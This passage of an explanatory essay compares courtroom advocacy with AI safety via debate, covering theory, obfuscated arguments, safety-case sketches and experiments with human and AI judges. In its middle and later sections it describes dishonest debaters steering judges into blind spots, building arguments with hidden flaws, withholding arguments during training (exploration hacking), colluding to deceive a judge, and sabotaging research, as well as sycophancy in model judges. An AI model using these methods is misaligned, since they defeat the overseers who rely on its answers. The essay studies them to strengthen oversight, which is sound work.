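The result depends on the parties having equal stakes and costs. If each flip cost the plaintiff twice as much, the plaintiff would buy fewer and the jury would see only about 54% heads. A limit on space would also invalidate the result, as in the example with ten signs, because both sides would fill their quota.

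Competition also works only if the opponent can supply what is missing. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competing persuaders never reveal less than they would by colluding if, roughly, each can provide alone any additional information that the group could have revealed together. A trial fails this condition if the prosecutor controls all the forensic tests, but can meet it if the defence lawyer can also order any test.

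Some defences of the adversarial system don't depend on its accuracy. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* defends it as a protection for individual dignity, and contrasts it with the view of law professors in Havana that a lawyer's first job was to determine whether the client was guilty. A defendant facing prison has a strong claim to someone who is wholly on their side. This reason doesn't carry over to a chatbot's arguments about, for example, congestion charges, because there is no defendant to protect.

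### Objections to the adversarial system

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that in most trials one side is wrong, so much of the money spent on advocacy goes to misleading the court. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defended the adversarial system against Tullock in 1988, partly because it gives control of a case to the parties, who bear its costs and benefits. But he also recognised that parties spend according to what they stand to win, which may be far more or far less than a correct verdict is worth to everyone else.

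The philosopher Susan Haack objects that advocacy isn't inquiry, because an advocate, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, starts with the answer. She accepts that two advocates might together do an inquirer's work if both searched thoroughly and each exposed the other's weak points. She doubts this happens often when one side has much more money or skill.

### Experiments on procedure

Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz divide adversarial justice into two parts, providing information and making a decision based on it, and point out that much of the economic work comparing procedures is about the first. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran experiments on both parts.

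In a test of Fuller's claim, some participants first saw a series of similar cases that led them to expect a particular verdict. The participants then heard the facts of a new case, either from one neutral presenter or from two opposing advocates. The earlier cases influenced verdicts less when opposing advocates presented the facts.

In another experiment, law students playing lawyers could pay to uncover facts. When the early facts went against their client, those working for one side searched harder than neutral investigators did. As a result, the judge saw a more even balance of evidence than existed. The extra searching helps when the early facts are misleading. But when one side has a much better case, it makes the dispute look closer than it is, so people may see two sides to a question that has a clear answer.

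Michael Block and colleagues compared inquisitorial and adversarial procedures in 2000 by testing how often each uncovered a hidden fact. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue to it. An opponent can follow up a suspicion, but can't ask about something they have no reason to suspect. An AI system that reviews another system's work may have the same weakness if it can't see information the other system has.

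### How much the lawyer matters

If the facts decided every case, it wouldn't matter who argued it. This is hard to test by comparing lawyers' results, because good lawyers may attract clients with stronger cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by studying murder cases in Philadelphia. From 1993, the courts there assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and the rest to private lawyers appointed by judges. The study covered 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

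Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defender had a conflict of interest. At a formal hearing early in the case, public defenders represented 59% of the defendants originally assigned to them and 15.5% of those originally assigned private lawyers. To keep the benefit of the near-random assignment, Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by their original assignment. Life sentences went to 26.2% of those assigned private lawyers and 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. Anderson and Heaton divided this gap of 6.7 percentage points by the 44-point gap in representation, and so estimated that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points.

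Adjusting for defendants' records and other differences gave an estimate of 16 percentage points, a 62% reduction in life sentences. Public defenders also reduced defendants' expected time in prison by 24% and murder convictions by 19%. The result for murder convictions is less certain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. There was no clear difference in how many defendants were found guilty of at least one charge.

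Eloquence in front of a jury probably explains only part of this. Clients of public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, perhaps often to lesser charges with shorter sentences. The private lawyers had little incentive to prepare, because they got a flat fee of $2,000 for preparing a murder trial and the first half-day in court, however long they worked. The public defenders were salaried and worked in teams with investigators.

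The study can't show which group of lawyers got more accurate results. But their cases had similar facts on average and different outcomes, so a defendant's sentence in Philadelphia partly reflected which lawyer they had been given.

### Experts who drift towards their side

Expert witnesses are supposed to be more reliable than lawyers because they testify under oath and give their own opinions, but one side still chooses and pays them. If prosecution experts usually favour the prosecution, prosecutors could be picking experts who already agree with them, or experts could be changing their views once hired.

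Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations by assigning the experts to sides. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same set of sex offenders from their files. Each expert met a lawyer for about 15 minutes, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The lawyer falsely claimed to work for the prosecution with half of the experts and for the defence with the other half. Only four experts guessed that it was an experiment.

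The experts used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a score of 30 out of 40 is a common threshold for concern. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time.

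The effect was smaller on a more mechanical test, the Static-99, and not every expert showed it. Experience made no difference. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that the team was surprised by how easy the effect was to find. When the researchers later sent the experts their scores, the experts tended to think that the bias affected other kinds of expert.

A court that hears one expert from each side can at least see that they disagree. If both drift equally far, the average of their scores is about right. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether both sides drifted or only one. With a single expert, a court can't see any drift, and neither can a user who tells a chatbot which side they are on and then asks for a neutral assessment.

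### What a chatbot user lacks

Even with these faults, a court gives its decision-makers several protections that a person alone with a chatbot doesn't have:

- An opponent. Nobody with a reason to find fault reads the chatbot's answer, demands its sources or looks for what it left out.
- Rules of evidence. Judges exclude much hearsay, meaning second-hand statements whose original speaker the other side can't question. Most of what a chatbot reports about the world is second-hand in this way.
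- Penalties. A lawyer who lies to a court can lose their licence, and a witness who lies can go to prison. A chatbot that invents a study has nothing comparable to lose, and the user may never find out.
- A trained judge with no stake in the case. Judges must step aside if a case affects them personally, but chatbot users often ask about their own health, money or relationships, and may badly want a particular answer.

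An overseer can set up some of these protections. The bank could have a separate team look for faults in the agent's changes, require the agent to hand over its full test logs, and make sure the engineer who approves a change isn't the one with a deadline to meet. It could also use AI systems as the opponent and the judge, as in proposals for AI debate.

### When the judge is a language model

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested how much advocacy affects AI judges. They took 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the human judges. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 versions of AI models then decided the cases. Each advocate argued for a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time if advocate quality made no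 difference.

Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. Because the cases had no agreed right answer, these figures measure how much the advocate mattered, not whether good advocacy led to better decisions. Suttle and Lillis found signs that the judges responded partly to legal content. When a model argued against itself and only one side had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, that side won more often with every judge tested, though usually by a small margin.

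Swapping the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and in 58% with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Random verdicts would change about 50% of the time. An overseer can easily test for this by running each case in both orders and ignoring any verdict that changes.

GPT-5 nano on that setting also seemed to be the hardest judge to persuade, since an advocate's skill made the least difference to its decisions. The researchers then had each judge decide a case without arguments and showed it one argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano changed its decision 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, with more time to reason, changed only 7% of the time. GPT-5 nano had apparently resisted the stronger advocates because it couldn't tell which argument was better. An overseer who tested it only with opposing advocates could have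 mistaken that resistance for independent judgment.

The Claude models had a different problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the prompt also contained its own earlier decision and the argument came as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. Using two advocates largely removes the problem, because the judge no longer has a single user's position to agree with.

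## What debate between AI systems assumes about its judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other before a human judge. Developers already train models on people's ratings of their answers, but ratings are of little use when raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Irving and his coauthors hoped that a second system, as capable as the first, would point out errors the judge would have missed.

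### How the game works

A debate has five steps:

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

After training, developers can stop at the second step and use the answer without holding a debate.

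Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until one of them has no reply, rather than listing every point about both places. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

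Unlike lawyers, the two systems choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. A critic can also win by exposing a single flaw, however many other points the opponent made. This rule suits a chain of reasoning, which fails if any link does, but not a case for the congestion charge that combines twenty weak studies. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the opponent has overstated it. They acknowledge that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

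Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that gives a false answer will usually lose to one that exposes it, and training should make both systems honest. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,000. The judge can't count them all but can add, and can check whether a single number is prime. The answer is 168, but Alice says 169. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 169. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and after at most ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. If Alice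 had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

Each split halves the range, so the debate can be short even when the range is huge. A debate about how many primes there are below a 90-digit number would take about 300 splits, although no computer could list them all.

Irving and colleagues generalize this using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one system gives the judge a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can settle the questions in a class called NP. If two systems debate perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,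 however long it takes.

Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes the problem of working out who would win from a given position in Go, if the number of moves is limited. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game out, and the judge only needs to know the rules and count the score.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worry that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion. They think debate would work with judges above some level of ability, but nobody yet knows whether people are above it.

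### Two error rates

Two numbers are enough to describe a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose one system proposes an answer and the other, the critic, tries to convince the judge that the answer has a flaw. Let *r* be the chance that the judge accepts a real flaw in a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that the judge accepts a nonexistent flaw in a correct one. They are like the rates at which a medical test comes back positive for sick and for healthy people.

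If the critic wins, the odds that the answer is wrong are multiplied by *r*/*s*. If the critic loses, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*). The table holds *r* at 0.8 and varies *s*.

| *r* | *s* | Critic wins: odds that the answer is wrong × | Critic loses: odds that the answer is right × |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
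| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

Suppose the critic wins with probability *r* = 0.8 when the answer is wrong and *s* = 0.6 when it is right. An overseer who starts at even odds should then be 57% confident that the answer is wrong if the critic wins, and 67% confident that it is right if the critic loses. If *s* is also 0.8, the verdict provides no information, because the critic is equally likely to win either way. A system that can argue for anything is good at making up flaws, which raises *s*. If *s* rises above *r*, a critic's win becomes evidence that the answer is right.

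The overseer also has to consider how often answers are wrong overall. If 95% of the bank agent's changes are safe, and the judge's *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.6, a change is still 93% likely to be safe after a critic wins against it. For a critic's win to lower that to 50%, *r* would have to be 19 times *s*.

Training can make use of a smaller gap between *r* and *s*. If critics win 80% of debates against wrong answers (*r*) and 75% against right ones (*s*), a critic's win has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. But the system proposing the answer wins 25% of debates when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, so over thousands of debates it gets more reward for being right. However, *s* may be higher than *r* for some kinds of question, even if it is lower on average, and training would then teach the system to give wrong answers to those questions.

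### Judges with blind spots

A dishonest debater can exploit a mistake that the judge makes consistently, whereas random mistakes add noise to the verdicts. Suppose the judge of the prime-counting debate wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about every other number up to 1,000. Alice can claim that there are 169 primes and count 91 as one of them at every split. Bob can only trace the false count down to 91, where the judge sides with Alice.

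If Alice gives the correct answer instead, Bob can win by claiming that she left out a prime and leading the debate to 91. For this question, *r* is 0 and *s* is 1, although the judge is right about 999 numbers out of 1,000. A judge who made mistakes at random on one number in 1,000 would reach the right verdict 99.9% of the time.

*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) describes a form of judge hacking in which debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and two co-authors argue that a judge's average accuracy isn't enough, because a dishonest debater can choose among all the claims it can reach.

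Irving and colleagues saw something similar in a test where two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and a third judged from only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but successful lies in the debates mostly led it to answer 8 or 9.

People can miss stylistic tricks as well as factual errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that tactics such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. These tactics raise *s* when a critic uses them against a right answer, and lower *r* when a system uses them to defend a wrong one.

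Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Suppose five judges each have rates of 0.8 and 0.6 and make their mistakes independently. If all five accept a flaw, the odds that the answer is wrong are multiplied by about 4.2, compared with 1.33 for a single judge. If all five reject it, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by 32, compared with 2. But if the five always make the same mistakes, they provide no more evidence than one judge.

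A jury can make a shared bias worse. If each of eleven independent jurors has only a 40% chance of accepting that a particular flaw is real, a majority will accept it only 25% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as training judges, giving more weight to those who do well on separate tests, and identifying the kinds of question that people can't judge reliably. The last would help most with blind spots that everyone shares, but someone has to find them before a debater does.

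### Whether the two sides are equally able

Developers can train two copies of the same model against each other, which should make the sides more evenly matched than many opposing lawyers are. As one copy improves, the other has to improve to keep winning. Irving and colleagues point out that this kind of training has produced superhuman players of Go and chess.

Equal skill doesn't guarantee the true side an advantage. Suppose better debaters raise *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 and *s* from 0.6 to 0.85. The likelihood ratio of a critic's win then falls from 1.33 to 1.06, although the two sides are as evenly matched as before. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that systems may also be better at arguing for some positions than for others, for reasons unrelated to the truth. Two copies of the same model would share that bias.

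As in court, the critic needs access to the facts. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Giving both systems the same files would help, but it wouldn't make them use what they find. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge instead of debating. The rewards discourage this, because a system that hides its opponent's error gives up a win. But a system might have goals that matter more to it than winning.

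### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the false figure, but Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that real critics often don't know where the error is. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

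They illustrate the problem with a very large number used in cryptography. In a slightly simplified version, Alice claims that the number is prime. She argues that it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But he can't tell which one without finding a factor, which neither debater can do. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because it gives him more chances to guess wrong.

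Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since Bob could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. They also describe a general method that works on other subjects. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the argument probably rests on several false claims. The debater doesn't know which ones are false, so knowing how the debater thinks wouldn't help the critic find them.

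Even an excellent judge can't make up for a critic that can't find the flaw. Suppose a judge accepts every real flaw and only 1% of spurious ones. If the critic can find the flaw in a wrong answer, a win for the critic has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of the answer being wrong. But suppose the argument for a wrong answer has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the critic can only pick a step at random. The critic then wins about 1.1% of the time against a wrong answer and 1% against a right one, so the ratio drops to 1.1.

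The critic could instead tell the judge that such a long argument must have a mistake. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is sound. If the judge accepts this objection, *s* rises, and if the judge rejects it, *r* falls. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for a critic to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

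This matters because a capable system may know an answer without having a short, checkable reason for it. An experienced doctor can often recognise an illness from having seen hundreds of cases, but might need a very long argument to justify the diagnosis to a layperson step by step. An AI system could be in the same position on many of the questions people most need its help with.

#### Writing the whole argument out

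*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one solution. A debater has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads it all and points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs unlimited computing power. The paper proves that the side arguing for the correct answer gets the larger expected reward even when its computing time is limited.

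The drawback is the length of the argument. For the bank's software, the agent would have to document how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of a computation that humans can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, as in the prime-counting game, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

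#### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes what the critic has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way.

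So Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the factoring example, he can give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. One figure is too low, but Alice doesn't know which, so on average she gains nothing by challenging them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some sound arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 claims, all of them true, and Bob rates each at 99%. If the claims are independent, his figures imply only a 37% chance that all of them are true. Alice can gain little by disputing any one figure, because each is off by only one percentage point.

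To win, Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one where small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If her conclusion would still hold with only 60 of the 100 claims, Bob's small reductions would make almost no difference. For the bank's software, this could mean many overlapping tests instead of one long proof that fails if any step does.

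An honest estimator wins on average against false arguments, whether or not they are stable, so the method sacrifices usefulness to preserve safety. It keeps *r* high but lets *s* rise for true answers that have no stable argument. With *r* at 0.99 and *s* at 0.6, a critic's win multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by only 1.65, but a critic's loss multiplies the odds that it is right by 40. An engineer could be quite confident in changes that survive such a debate, but would also reject many good ones.

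An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. In an online comment, Irving stresses that the result also requires Alice to know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. He adds that most experiments since the original proposal have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so it is little reassurance that they haven't found any.

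### What a safety case would also need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Theirs is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

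- Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps that fraction small while the system is in use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a system deliberately avoids good arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For instance, both debaters might withhold a counterargument that they don't want humans to know about. The judge can't take account of a flaw that nobody mentions, and the debates would look normal. One possible check is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater starts losing much more often, the earlier training had missed strong arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest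 several checks like this but say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

The second claim requires a way around obfuscated arguments, and human judges who reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates come down to. The fourth claim limits where debate could be used. A company may be able to tolerate a system that gives bad research suggestions 1% of the time, but a bank couldn't tolerate the same rate of bad software changes if any one of them could empty its customers' accounts. Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low by having the agent work in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the company resets after each task.

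They don't think a developer could make a strong case along these lines today, though they expect better techniques to help. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of these researchers have worked, also describes every existing form of debate as insufficient in some way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after building it.

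### How much the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so debate would be of limited use if judges had to read every word. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge needs to read. In their method, Alice writes down the result, 0 or 1, of every step in a computation. Bob either accepts the computation or gives the number of a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that number, then looks up the step's result and its two inputs.

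If the computation has *m* steps, the judge reads at most about log₂(*m*) + 3 bits (zeros or ones), which is 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any question that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

These results again assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes mistakes. With a real judge, the verdict depends on one small check. If the judge has rates of 0.8 and 0.6 on that check, a critic's win has a ratio of 1.33 whether the computation has a thousand steps or a billion. But a check that takes a minute is easy to repeat, so an overseer could give it to several people who are unlikely to share blind spots.

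The judge must also be able to understand the final step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about one line of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Even without knowing what all the terms mean, the judge may be able to check whether the line follows from the ones before it. A debate about the congestion charge is more likely to end with a question such as whether Stockholm is similar enough to the user's city, and the judge can't settle that by checking a single step of logic.

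## Experiments on debate with human and AI judges

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge picks the right one. Many compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate tries to convince the judge of one answer. The researchers usually pick the consultant's answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

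The early results, from 2022 to 2024, were mixed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge, except for short passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between skilled human debaters and 74% of the time after consultancies, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 5.3 and 2.8. When GPT-4 did the arguing, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better result to longer debates, the hidden story and the judge's freedom to ask questions. Akbir Khan and colleagues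 then found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks where nothing was hidden, and on those tasks judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters passing on evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better reasoning about evidence the judge already had.

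### People as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as exascale supercomputers and 3D-printed organs. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false. For example, one pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

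Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

If judges are equally likely to be wrong whichever statement is true, a verdict after a debate has a likelihood ratio of 57.6 ÷ 42.4, or about 1.4. Someone who started at even odds and learned only the verdict should move to 58%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ratio could plausibly be from 0.9 to 2.1. Chance could also explain the 9-point gap between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. There is stronger evidence that debate improved on people's first answers, which in this group were less accurate than a coin toss.

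Judges who were more confident were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled people who judged alone with people who later discussed the debate in a group. After reading the debate, and before any discussion, 61.3% gave the correct verdict. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct. The ratio of correct to incorrect verdicts was therefore 3 for this confident group, compared with 1.6 for the whole pool.

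In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o made the arguments, with access to reference sources, and participants could question it.

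Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ratio of right to wrong answers was already 1.7 before debate and rose to 2.3 after it, so debate multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.4. In Carro and colleagues' study, where people were less accurate to begin with, debate nearly doubled the odds.

The consultancies show how an argument can be weak evidence for the truth and still make people less accurate. When the consultant disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched 74.7% of the time if the consultant was right and 50.7% of the time if the consultant was wrong. Being persuaded was therefore evidence for the consultant's answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. But participants had been right at first in 140 of these 223 sessions, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually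 wrong. Switching gained them about 62 right answers and lost them about 71.

This affected participants with mainstream views most. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. Among sceptical participants, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also scored people's confidence by the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies, where they heard only one advocate, they scored 0.335, which is worse than answering "50%" every time.

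### Padding, jargon and speaking order

The debaters in these studies tried to win, but the researchers didn't give either side better rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues did, in debates about detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, two AI debaters that had read the story accused different suspects. Each of the 369 human judges saw one debate and hadn't read the story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (tying later judgements to whatever the judge hears first).

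The shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using these devices (see the previous section) has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and moved none away; otherwise they generated a new version. Because of this selection, an arguer who used jargon without testing it first would probably gain less than 8.6 points. However, training a system against a judge also favours arguments that persuade the judge, so the selected debates may be a fair guide to what an overseer would face.

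Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of debates when right and 59% when wrong, so a win for the first speaker had a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. Speaking order may not explain the whole difference, because the side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder to solve.

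The 88 participants who correctly named the side using a device voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Participants weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so careful readers may simply be better at detective stories. Still, asking what physical evidence supports each side takes a judge very little effort.

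### AI models as judges

Using people to judge every debate would be slow and expensive, so overseers would like to use AI models that are weaker than the debaters but more trusted. Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to such models. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after reading a debate, and the likelihood ratio of its verdict if errors are symmetric.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
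|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 13 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The larger models were still far more accurate than people, mostly because they already knew the facts. Debate could therefore add little to their accuracy, and it could persuade them to give up correct answers. The results might be different on questions that the judge can't answer from memory, which are the ones an overseer cares about.

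Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on harder problems in programming and visual logic. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Unlike the consultants in the studies above, the proposer argued for its own answer, not one the researchers had assigned.

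The researchers scored judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed what judges wrote when reaching correct verdicts, to see how often the judges had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
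|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without testing it, treating it as testimony from a source that knew no more than the judge did.

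The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and about as many of the right ones as before. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A right solution is then 3 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. If the judge approves only 21% of wrong solutions, it is about 4.3 times as likely.

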